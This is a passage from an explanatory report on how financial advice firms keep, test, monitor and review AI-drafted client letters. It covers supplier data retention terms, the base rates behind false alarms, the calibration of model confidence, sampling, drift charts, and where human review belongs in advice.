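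Cooley also warns that keeping everything is risky, because an examiner can use a transcript against a firm that had no duty to keep it. But deleting a required transcript may itself break the rule. Cooley therefore recommends deciding in advance what to keep from each type of meeting, and perhaps banning notetakers from calls with lawyers. This is sensible advice for limiting the firm's legal risk, but clients have different interests. If the wealth manager had kept the summary and deleted the transcript, the client would have lost the best evidence that she had mentioned the flat.

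### The duty to delete

Under data protection law (the GDPR and its UK version), a firm may keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The law sets no fixed number of years. A client can ask the firm to erase her data, but the firm can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

The wealth manager could therefore keep the trace of the October letter, but it would have more trouble justifying long-term storage of an abandoned draft that discussed the client's divorce. The firm could set different retention periods for different tasks. It might keep the full trace of every letter it sends for at least six years, but delete the text of abandoned drafts after a few months and keep only the model version and the results of its checks. It also has to limit who can read the traces, because a complete set would bring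 together the most sensitive parts of its clients' files.

### What the supplier shows and stores

How much of the trace a firm can fill in depends partly on how it buys the model. If its own software sends each request to the model, it can store everything that goes in and comes out. If it buys a finished assistant, the vendor may add its own instructions, choose which passages to attach, and change the underlying model. The firm then needs the vendor to supply the missing fields.

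Suppliers of office chatbots sell tools for keeping records of their use. Microsoft's Purview software can store and search employees' prompts to the Copilot assistant and its replies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, let large customers export conversations to an archive. These tools show what the model received and wrote, but not how it produced the text. Suppliers of the leading commercial models generally keep their training data and the details of their safety filters secret, and some return only a summary of the model's intermediate reasoning.

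A firm can't use its supplier's logs as an archive, because the supplier deletes them too soon. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for detecting misuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes such customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. Both companies keep data longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. By the time the client complained about her October letter, the supplier would normally have deleted its copy eleven months earlier.

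Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the supplier doesn't normally store their prompts or the model's answers. Both companies decide which customers qualify. Anthropic makes exceptions to comply with the law and combat misuse, and it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Zero retention reduces the risk that client data will leak from the supplier, but it doesn't reduce the firm's own duty to keep records, and it can make the firm's trace the only copy of the prompts and answers.

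These terms can change quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring data retention for its most capable models, known as Mythos-class. Customers with zero retention had to turn on storage in any workspace where they wanted to use these models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by September, after complaints from business customers, the company was retreating from the requirement. Anthropic said a new safeguards system would "eventually" give customers the protections of zero retention. A firm that had promised clients its supplier stored nothing would have needed to check that promise before upgrading in June.

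The terms for the same model can also depend on who sells it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic processes the data when a customer uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, but Amazon processes it when the customer uses Amazon Bedrock.

### What a supplier's safety filters don't test

Suppliers monitor how customers use their models mainly to enforce their own policies, for example against hacking or building weapons. A supplier's filter would not flag a letter recommending a bond fund, even if the client needed the money for a flat in the spring. The filter isn't designed to apply the FCA's rules, and it can't take the flat into account if the input doesn't mention it.

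This is one reason to take seriously the FCA's October warning, reported by O'Hanlon, about "overreliance" on AI providers. A firm risks enforcement if it relies on its supplier's assurances without testing them, or if its contract prevents a meaningful audit, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). The law firm interprets the FCA's position to be that a lack of access to a system's controls is no defence. In November, the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

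After work with around 140 firms in 2025, the FCA described assessing whether suppliers' use of AI fits a firm's own approach to risk as a "challenge", according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). It added no new requirements on the subject. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* notes that in March 2026 the FCA also named reliance on third parties as a source of concentration risk among investment managers. When many firms depend on the same few companies, a fault in one widely used model could cause many firms to send out similar bad letters in the same week.

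### Testing again after an update

Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the newest version. This postpones changes, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and they may change the filters or search tools around a model without changing its name. The Mills Review cited such changes as a reason to rely more on live monitoring, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

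A firm can test for changes without seeing inside the model. It keeps a fixed set of past tasks with the correct facts marked, runs the old and new versions on them, and compares the errors. Suppose the wealth manager has 200 test letters. The old version makes a serious error in four and the new one in ten. Two letters have serious errors under both versions, so the new version introduces serious errors in eight letters and fixes them in two.

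If the versions were equally good, each of those ten changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. A split of eight to two or more uneven, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the new version is worse, so staff should read the eight letters. If all eight leave out something the client said, the firm has probably found a real fault.

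The firm should repeat the test on a schedule as well as after announced updates, because the supplier may not announce every change. It should also replace some of the test letters from time to time, since advisers' requests will change.

### Contracts, and firms too small to negotiate them

A good contract gives the firm notice before the model changes, time to test the new version while the old one is still available, and a way to export its logs. It also covers audits, deletion, and what happens to the firm's data if the firm leaves. Saurack advises US brokers to ban suppliers from training models on client data and to hold them to the brokers' own standards for reporting breaches. An SEC privacy rule, Regulation S-P, gives brokers 30 days to tell customers about unauthorised access to their data, even if the breach happened at a supplier. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience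 Act generally requires financial firms to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit when a technology supplier supports a critical or important function.

A two-person advice firm will usually have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. It may not qualify for zero retention, and it has little chance of auditing a company that serves millions of customers. Business customers can change a supplier's terms when enough of them object, as happened when Anthropic backed down over retention. Small firms may benefit from concessions that larger ones win, but they can't rely on larger firms to want the same things.

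Small firms can buy from a specialist software company that already provides the logs and version details financial firms need, although this adds another supplier to check. They can run a model on their own computers, where it won't change until they replace it, but few have the staff to maintain one. Any firm can also save its own copy of each prompt, draft and final letter, and run 20 or 30 test letters every month. If a supplier won't disclose which model version produced an answer or which documents it used, a small firm can still use the product to tidy up internal notes, without using it for recommendations to clients.

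## What does a warning mean, and when should a person act on it?

The trace of the wealth manager's October letter lists several check results, which call for different responses. The launch date was certainly wrong, and the word "guaranteed" was probably a problem. The model judge missed the most serious fault, which was that the letter ignored the client's plan to buy a flat. A firm has to decide in advance how to respond to each result, including a clean one.

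### From a score to a decision

| Response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The draft moves on without a warning | Every check passed |
| Correct | Software changes the text and records the change | The charge should be £260, not £320 |
| Hold | The draft waits for missing information | The client's risk questionnaire has expired |
| Escalate | Someone with the right knowledge reviews the draft | A model judge rates the account of risk as one-sided |
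| Block | Nobody can send the draft in its current form | The draft contains another client's account number |

A fixed rule gives a yes or no, so the firm can tie a response directly to the result. Model judges and trained detectors often return a score, and the firm picks a threshold above which the software flags the draft. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound drafts.

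Choosing between detectors involves the same trade-off. *HalluDetect* (2025) compared three of them on a legal chatbot's answers. Two caught 97% to 98% of the hallucinations, but only 28% to 31% of their flags were correct. The third caught 81%, and 55% of its flags were correct.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a larger firm's AI assistant drafts 10,000 routine client letters a month, and reviewers read only those a check flags. About 2% of the drafts contain a material error, meaning one serious enough to mislead the client or cost her money. The check has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

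Of the 200 drafts with errors, the check flags 180 and misses 20. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound drafts, or 5%. The reviewers therefore receive 670 drafts, of which 180 contain errors, a precision of 27%. The check correctly handles 90% of faulty drafts and 95% of sound ones, but nearly three in four warnings are false because there are 49 sound drafts for every faulty one.

The share of drafts that contain an error is the base rate. The same check, applied to 10,000 drafts, gives very different results as the base rate changes:

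| Base rate | Drafts flagged | Flagged drafts with an error | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |
| 20% | 2,200 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 2% | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 517 | 18 | 3% |

Researchers often test checks on collections in which about half the answers are wrong. A supplier could honestly report 95% precision from such a test, and most of the firm's warnings would still be false. The last row shows that if the drafting model improves and the check stays the same, fewer letters contain errors, but each warning is less likely to be right.

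Real documents show the same effect. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts read 1,161 peer reviews of AI research papers and found 20 that made false claims about the paper, a base rate of 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20 reviews and was right about 17. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, flagged all 20 reviews with false claims but also 376 sound ones, so only 5% of its flags were correct.

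False alarms take time to read, and they also contribute to what computer security teams call alert fatigue, in which analysts facing too many alerts leave some uninvestigated or judge them less well. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

### Is it better to read every draft?

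Suppose the firm's reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the drafts they read. They find 126 of the 180 flagged errors and overlook 54. With the 20 that the check missed, 74 of the 200 errors reach clients. If the reviewers read all 10,000 drafts and still caught 70%, 60 errors would still reach clients. The firm would catch 14 more errors for about fifteen times the work.

However, the reviewers might not keep up that 70%. Unless the firm hires many more of them, each draft gets far less time. Errors also become rarer, falling from about one draft in four to one in fifty, and people tend to miss rare things. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues describe experiments in which the share of targets that people missed rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% only because targets had become less common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites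 a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs in trained staff, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

These experiments involved searching images, so the effect on people reading letters may differ. In some experiments, the effect appeared only when participants were told after each case whether they had been right, and people reviewing letters seldom are. But even a modest effect would matter here. If reviewers caught less than 63% of errors when reading everything, more than 74 errors would remain, and the firm would do better to read only the flagged drafts.

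### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that a draft contains an error, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error if there is one, L the loss if the error reaches the client, and c the cost of the review. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × d × L. It is worth doing when that exceeds c, which means when

p > c / (dL)

If a review costs £10, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and an error costs £2,000, a draft is worth reviewing when its chance of containing an error exceeds 10 / (0.7 × 2,000), or about 0.7%. A flagged draft has a 27% chance, so reviewing it prevents an average loss of £376. An unflagged draft has a 0.2% chance, so reviewing it would prevent an average loss of only £3. Without the check, every draft would have a 2% chance, which is above the threshold, and the firm would have to read all 10,000. The check's main benefit is that the firm can reasonably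 leave most of them unread.

The rule also helps a firm set a detector's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall to 95% but double the false alarm rate to 10%. The detector would then flag 1,170 drafts, 500 more than before. Ten of the extra drafts (2%) would contain errors, so they would still be worth reading, even though overall precision would fall from 27% to 16%. By the same reasoning, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-OSS-120B in Lin and colleagues' test would mean reading 376 more texts to find three more errors. That rate of 0.8% only just justifies the work at these costs.

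Reviewers can also decide how long to spend on each draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice in minutes. If an existing error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to fix if the reviewer misses it, checking saves time overall when more than 0.85% of drafts contain errors. In this analysis, if a reviewer adjusts her effort correctly, a better drafting model saves her time but leaves the error rate in the reviewed letters unchanged, until the drafts are good enough not to need checking.

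Lijo also calculates the time lost by misjudging the error rate. Someone who believes the rate is ten times lower than it is loses about 33 minutes per draft, once the extra errors are counted, compared with about seven minutes for someone who believes it is ten times higher. These figures come from a theoretical model, but they give a firm a reason to review more when it is unsure of its error rate.

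The cost rule also uses an average loss, but a wrong date may cost nothing while a wrong recommendation may cost a client her deposit on a flat. The loss must include what the client loses as well as any compensation the firm pays. Otherwise the firm would review less whenever clients were unlikely to notice an error or complain.

Losses also matter more when they fall on vulnerable clients. Someone who is ill or recently bereaved may be less able to spot a mistake or recover from it. If the firm values an error in a letter to such a client at £20,000, the threshold falls to 0.07%, and even an unflagged draft needs a review. The law may also require a review whatever the calculation shows, as FINRA's rule does for messages to more than 25 retail investors.

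### Does a model know when it is wrong?

To apply the rule, a firm needs the probability that a draft contains an error. The easiest way to get a figure is to ask the model how confident it is. These figures are calibrated if they match results over many cases, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right.

Well-calibrated confidence scores don't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which is right 80% of the time, and reports 80% confidence for every answer, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to review. A model can also rank its answers fairly well while overstating its confidence in all of them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*,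 asked a model to tackle 87 open mathematical problems. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, and it solved 10%. But in about 71% of the possible pairings of a solved problem with an unsolved one, it had given the solved problem the higher chance.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on topics including science, logic and life expectancy. The models were overconfident overall but underconfident on easy questions. The most relevant test for finance is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), in which models worked as agents on invented finance and insurance documents.

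| Test | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: all questions | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues: guess a person's age at death within one year | 34% | 10% |
| Michael and colleagues: guess it within 20 years | 81% | 92% |
| Sánchez: GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98% | 83% |
| Sánchez: Fable 5, answers given at least 90% confidence, relevant documents only | 94% | 95% |
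| Sánchez: the same, with irrelevant documents added | 94% | 89% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers in the easier condition at least 90% confidence, although the automatic grader marked 21 of them wrong. A firm that reviewed only answers below 90% confidence would have reviewed none of them. The grader sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the model probably got fewer than 21 wrong. Fable 5's confidence was more informative, but it became too high when the model had to search through irrelevant documents, as it would in a real client file.

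A firm can't assume that a newer or more accurate model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-option questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

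More reasoning doesn't always bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence and its accuracy on logic problems grew from 34 to 47 percentage points after the model worked through them.

A firm can calibrate the scores itself, using drafts that its advisers have marked. Staff group the drafts by score, and the firm uses each group's measured error rate in the cost rule. If 12 of 400 drafts with scores above 90% contain an error, the rate is 3%, and the whole group needs review at the costs above. The firm needs more evidence to show that a group is safe to leave unread. To be 95% confident that the group's error rate is below 0.7%, it would need 418 drafts without an error.

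### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many firms can't review every draft that deserves it, so they have to choose. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of choosing, using three small open models' answers to questions about company filings. Even when a model gave the same answer eight times, the answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time.

For one of the models, Wang calculated what share of the errors reviewers would see if they read only 20% of its answers. A random selection would contain 20% of the errors, and the answers the model itself rated least likely to be true would contain 37%. Selecting answers with a probe, a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity, raised this to 45%, which still left more than half the errors unread. The probe works only if the firm runs the model itself, and it did worse on a new type of question without retraining.

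Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of medical records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy with human help, people would have to review 39% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 30% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The calculation assumes a level of reviewer performance rather than measuring it, so a firm should use these shares only to compare models.

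Higher accuracy targets require much more review. *Pinocchio* (2026) sorts outputs into three tiers by confidence. Reaching 95% accuracy meant reviewing 78% to 79% of outputs, only about a fifth fewer than with random selection. In a finance test, 27 of the 571 answers in the most trusted tier (4.7%) were wrong. This is far above the 0.7% threshold in the example, so a firm with the example's costs would have to review the "reliable" answers as well.

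An older approach, described in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), starts with weaker models as judges and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones. The method decided almost 80% of cases and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. A firm would have to give the undecided cases to a person.

The most suspicious answer isn't always the best one to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by multiplying the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily someone could fix it and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of review. In a test on 720 answers, half of them wrong, there was enough capacity to review 20%. Ranking by suspicion alone led to about 43 corrected answers and the formula led to about 102, although both methods selected almost the same number of wrong answers.

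That gain came mainly from errors with an obvious correction, such as a wrong number. With the formula, more of the serious errors went unread overall, including, in one run, every answer that exaggerated the scope of its evidence. At the wealth manager, reviewers working through a queue like this might correct many fund charges but let a letter go out that ignored the client's plan to buy a flat. A firm can reduce this risk by reserving some reviewer time for serious errors that are hard to fix.

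A full queue changes the calculation too, because each extra case delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the decision to refer a case depend partly on the reviewers' workload. It also addresses the problem that the system gets human feedback only on the cases it refers. If it wrongly treats a type of letter as safe, nobody reads those letters, so the system gets no feedback to correct the mistake.

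Reviewers may also check a case differently depending on what they know about it. In a small experiment by Lijo, AI reviewers checked drafts containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when they had the true rate. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but a firm that labels drafts "low risk" should test whether its staff react the same way.

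### Sampling what the checks passed

The firm in the example can count its false alarms because reviewers read every flagged draft. The 20 missed errors are among the 9,330 unflagged drafts, so the firm has experienced staff carefully read a random sample of those to estimate how many errors were missed.

Suppose they read 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the firm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. The shortcut known as the rule of three gives the same answer, since 3/300 is 1%. But at a 1% error rate, the check would miss 93 errors a month, not 20, and its recall would be about 66%, not 90%. The firm can't rule that out from a clean sample of this size.

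A clean sample is also quite likely. In the example, a sample of 300 drafts would contain none of the 20 missed errors 52% of the time. If the readers catch only 70% of the errors they see, they would report a clean sample nearly two times in three. To have a 95% chance of including at least one missed error, the firm would need to read about 1,300 drafts in a month. It could instead combine samples of 300 from five months, provided the system didn't change in that time.

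Real evaluations have the same limit. Sánchez reviewed 25 answers that the automatic grader had passed and found no mistakes, but noted that up to about 13% of such answers could still be wrong.

A simple random sample may also include very few of the drafts that matter most. If 500 of the unflagged letters go to vulnerable clients, a sample of 300 would contain about 16 of them. Stratified sampling divides the drafts into groups and samples each separately. The firm might read 150 letters to vulnerable clients and 150 of the others. If it found three errors in the first group and none in the second, it would estimate a 2% error rate for vulnerable clients. To estimate the rate for all unflagged letters, it must weight the groups by their size, which gives about 0.1%. Dividing the three errors by the 300 letters read would give 1%, almost ten times the weighted estimate.

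The missed errors are unlikely to be typical. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that model judges checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested, including new instructions and several votes per note, made detection good enough to use. People reading the sample should therefore compare each letter with the full transcript as well as the summary.

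Reviewing unflagged cases can also reduce errors directly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefit payments. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases met the error target in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25. Even when AI flagged every detectable error, the extra review raised the number from 21 to 27.

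### Noticing drift

A firm can look for drift by plotting a few figures each week, such as the share of drafts flagged, the share that advisers edit heavily, and the error rate in samples. In the example, the check normally flags 6.7% of drafts, or about 168 in a week with 2,500. The count will vary by chance, so a common control chart sets limits three standard deviations above and below the normal count, here 130 and 205 flags. Staff investigate any week outside those limits.

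If the error rate doubled to 4%, the check would flag about 210 drafts a week, and the chart would probably raise an alarm within a week or two. If the rate rose only to 3%, the check would flag about 189 drafts a week, and an alarm would take about ten weeks on average. Limits of two standard deviations would detect the change sooner but produce two or three false alarms a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a choice between false alarms and delay. Methods that add up small deviations from week to week can detect a gradual change sooner.

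The chart counts only what the check can detect, which is a serious weakness. If the summaries began omitting more of what clients said and the check missed the omissions, the line would stay flat. So the firm also needs to chart the error rate in the samples people review, although small samples make that line much less steady. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that combining a few human labels with many from another model shortened the time to an alarm, and that more accurate labelling models worked better.

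Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring tools typically use two statistics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits measurements such as letter length, and looks for the largest gap between the old and new distributions. The Population Stability Index (PSI) suits categories:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 80% of the assistant's letters used to be about investments, 15% about pensions and 5% about tax, and the shares are now 60%, 20% and 20%. The index is 0.28. Credit modellers often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. The firm should now test the tax letters, although the change doesn't show that they are wrong.

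Finding the cause can take longer than noticing the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that suppliers of hosted models rarely give version identifiers or detailed notices of updates. Staff can rerun the fixed test letters to see whether the model has changed, then look at recent changes to documents, instructions and advisers' requests.

An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Before launch, the firm should decide who receives each alarm, how quickly they must investigate, and what they may switch off.

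### After a confirmed error

Suppose the wealth manager confirms that its assistant omitted the client's flat from her meeting summary. The first step is to contain the problem. The firm can stop the assistant from using its own summaries as sources, require advisers to read the transcript before they approve a letter, and suspend the deletion of old traces. If there is still time, an adviser should call the client before she invests.

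Next, staff look for similar cases. The version records in the traces may show when the fault began. A model can search transcripts from that date for spending plans that the summaries omit. This search can be broad, because missing an affected client is worse than reading some sound letters. Even if only 5% of the results were real omissions, that would be well above the 0.7% threshold. Staff should also read a sample of the transcripts the search didn't flag.

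The firm then has to put things right for the clients it finds. Some need only a corrected letter, while others may need new advice, or compensation if they have already lost money. The Consumer Duty requires UK firms to act in good faith to remedy foreseeable harm they have caused retail customers, with compensation where appropriate, so a firm shouldn't wait for each client to complain.

Firms must also report some errors to a regulator. UK firms must tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to know, which would probably include a fault that affected many clients' advice. If a letter disclosed another client's data, the firm generally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. US brokers must report certain serious violations to FINRA within 30 days of concluding that a violation occurred.

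Finally, the firm fixes the check as well as the assistant. If the firm only rewrites the instructions for summaries, the judge will still miss the next omission. Staff can give the judge the full transcript, add the affected letters to the test set, and measure recall and false alarms again on drafts they set aside. If the judge still misses omissions, a person has to look for them.

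## Where does human review belong in client advice and similar decisions?

A reviewer can find an omission only by looking at the right moment with the right documents. Financial advice goes through several steps before a client receives a letter, and a fact lost in an early step is hard to spot later. To decide where to put its reviewers, a firm needs to know what must be correct in the advice and which steps could introduce errors.

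### What a recommendation has to fit

Before a firm in the UK or the EU gives personal investment advice, it must learn about the client's experience of investing, her finances and her aims. Her finances include how much she could afford to lose, and her aims include how long she can leave the money invested. A client who is willing to take risks may still be unable to afford a loss, because she needs the money next year. The recommendation must be suitable, meaning that it fits her experience, finances and aims. If the firm can't get this information, it must not make a recommendation.

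US brokers follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that took effect in 2020. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and may not put its own interests first. It has to weigh the investment's risks, rewards and costs against the customer's circumstances, including when the customer will need the money. A broker could still break the rule by recommending a fund that matched those circumstances, if it chose the fund over a cheaper equivalent because it paid more commission. US investment advisers come under a separate law and owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty that covers the whole relationship.

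*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, describes three kinds of help that UK rules treat separately. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options without recommending anything to them personally. Targeted support, which firms have been able to offer since April 2026, is a recommendation designed for a group of people who share characteristics. Personal advice is a recommendation to one person, based on their own circumstances.

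Suppose a woman of 62 keeps her whole pension in cash. As guidance, a firm could explain that inflation reduces what cash will buy and that share prices can fall. As targeted support, it could suggest a mixed fund it has chosen for people in their early sixties who won't touch their pensions for ten years. Telling her how much of her own pension to move would be personal advice.

With targeted support, staff can approve the group and the suggestion before any customer sees them. Personal advice is new each time, so a firm that wants human approval needs a person to review each recommendation.

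### From first facts to later review

Advice firms are extending their use of AI from taking notes towards making recommendations. In *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026), a survey by the investment platform Fidelity Adviser Solutions, 48% of UK advisers said their firm was using or introducing AI to transcribe meetings and write notes, up from 25% a year earlier. The share using or introducing it for suitability assessments and reports rose faster, from 11% to 40%. It was 62% among firms with six or more advisers and 24% among smaller ones.

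The table divides advice into eight steps and suggests a check for each.

| Step | What AI does now | What can go wrong | Which check fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Collects details from forms, statements and old files | A fact is missing or out of date | The client confirms the facts before anyone uses them |
| Summarising the meeting | Transcribes and condenses the conversation | A need or a worry disappears | The adviser approves the summary against the recording |
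| Assessing risk tolerance | Scores a questionnaire and compares it with the client's remarks | The score measures willingness to take risk but not ability to bear a loss | The adviser discusses the result with the client |
| Research | Finds and condenses fund documents | The source is old, or the model misreads it | The adviser opens the source of any figure she relies on |
| Recommendation | Compares products and proposes investments | The proposal would suit a different client | A named adviser approves it |
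| Letter | Drafts the explanation | Figures are wrong or the tone is one-sided | Automatic checks run first, then the adviser approves it |
| Execution | Fills in forms, and rarely places trades | The amount, account or fund is wrong | Software enforces fixed limits, and a person approves large transactions |
| Later review | Looks for changes and drafts annual reports | The client's plans change and nobody asks | An adviser contacts flagged clients and a sample of the others |

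Prior approval suits most of these steps, because a client who waits a day for a letter loses little.

The early steps deserve more of an adviser's time than most firms' process charts suggest. A misread fund charge usually spoils one figure, but a client need missing from the summary can distort the risk assessment, the recommendation and the letter while leaving them consistent with one another.

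### A missing £60,000

Suppose the wealth manager lets its assistant propose investments as well as draft letters. A new client is 62 and has £400,000 in her pension. Forty minutes into a recorded meeting, she says she will need £60,000 in 18 months to pay off her mortgage. She also says she plans to work until 67 and doesn't worry much when markets fall.

The assistant's summary includes her retirement date and her attitude to risk but omits the £60,000. Working from the summary, the assistant proposes moving the whole pension into a fund with 80% of its money in shares and drafts a letter explaining why. That might be reasonable for money she won't touch for years, but not for money she needs in 18 months.

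If share prices fall by 30% before she withdraws the money and the rest of the fund keeps its value, the fund will fall by 24%. Her pension will be worth £304,000, or £244,000 after the withdrawal. If the firm had kept £60,000 in cash and put £340,000 in the fund, she would have £258,400 left, so the omission costs her £14,400. The advice would have been unsuitable even if share prices rose and she gained from the mistake, because it put at risk money she had said she needed.

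The letter agrees with the summary, so it passes both the grounding check and the model judge, as the letter to the client with the flat did.

A compliance officer who reviews the final letter will find a clear, balanced explanation of a fund that suits the client as described in the summary. Even if she knows a lot about pensions and spends an hour on the letter, she has no way to discover the mortgage. The adviser who held the meeting has a better chance because she may remember the remark, but she may have seen a dozen clients since, so the firm can't rely on her memory.

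A reviewer can find the missing £60,000 by comparing the summary with the recording, but an hour of conversation runs to about 9,000 words, which takes most people more than half an hour to read. Software can speed this up by listing every passage that mentions a sum of money or a date, although it might miss a remark such as "I want the mortgage gone before I stop working".

Asking the client is quicker, but if the firm sends her a few paragraphs of summary, she may approve them despite an omission because nothing in them is false. She is more likely to notice the problem in a fixed list of facts that includes the line "Money you expect to withdraw in the next five years: none", because the omission then appears as a false statement that she can correct. If the line is blank, software can hold the draft until someone fills it in, as it does when a risk questionnaire has expired.

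Confirming facts with the client also works when she mentioned the mortgage only in an unrecorded phone call, or when her plans have changed since the meeting. Some clients will approve the list without reading it, so it may be better for the adviser to go through it aloud with them. This takes a few minutes and can prevent a loss of thousands of pounds, so under the cost rule it is worth doing even if such omissions are uncommon.

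The firm should confirm the facts before the assistant proposes anything. An adviser who learns about the mortgage at that stage can set aside £60,000 and continue, but if she learns about it after the client has signed the forms, she has to redo the recommendation, the letter and perhaps the investment.

### What firms say about their own tools

Morgan Stanley, a US bank with about 15,000 financial advisers, has published more about its tools than most firms. Both of its main tools for advisers use OpenAI's models. The Assistant, which the bank fully rolled out in September 2023, is a chatbot that answers advisers' questions from the bank's own research. Debrief takes notes in client meetings if the client consents. It summarises the meeting, saves a note in the bank's client database and drafts an email for the adviser to edit and send (Morgan Stanley, 2024).

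Celent's *Morgan Stanley Wealth Management* (2025), a consultancy's award summary based on the bank's information, describes how advisers review Debrief's output. The adviser receives a link to the notes, edits them and the draft email "if needed", and sends the client a summary of the meeting. Debrief saves an average of 30 minutes for each hour-long meeting. Reading the full transcript every time would use up that saving, so probably few advisers do.

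The email gives the client a chance to notice that something is missing. None of the published accounts makes clear whether an adviser must approve the note before the tool saves it. An adviser could correct the email and leave the same mistake in the client's file.

The bank tested Debrief before launch on sets of examples covering different types of meeting, according to OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, a case study from the supplier. Staff measured whether the tool captured important action items without introducing errors. The bank also runs a fixed set of sample questions every day to look for weaknesses. These tests are sensible, but a tool could capture every action item, such as sending the client a form, and still leave out a fact about the client, such as her remark that she will need £60,000.

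The best-known result is that 98% of adviser teams use the Assistant. This shows that advisers find it useful, but it doesn't measure how often the Assistant is wrong. Neither the bank's announcement nor the two other accounts give an error rate for either tool. The small print of the 2024 announcement tells readers to "always verify the results of any AI-generated output".

In that announcement, Vince Lumia, who runs the bank's client segments, called the human touch "fundamental". Two years later he suggested that AI might let advisers serve three times as many clients, and that it could one day be the main source of advice for people with substantial but not very large savings (Shaw, 2026, *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*). An adviser who took on three times as many clients and worked the same hours would have a third as much time for each. She would have to shorten her reviews unless AI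 saved her enough time on other work.

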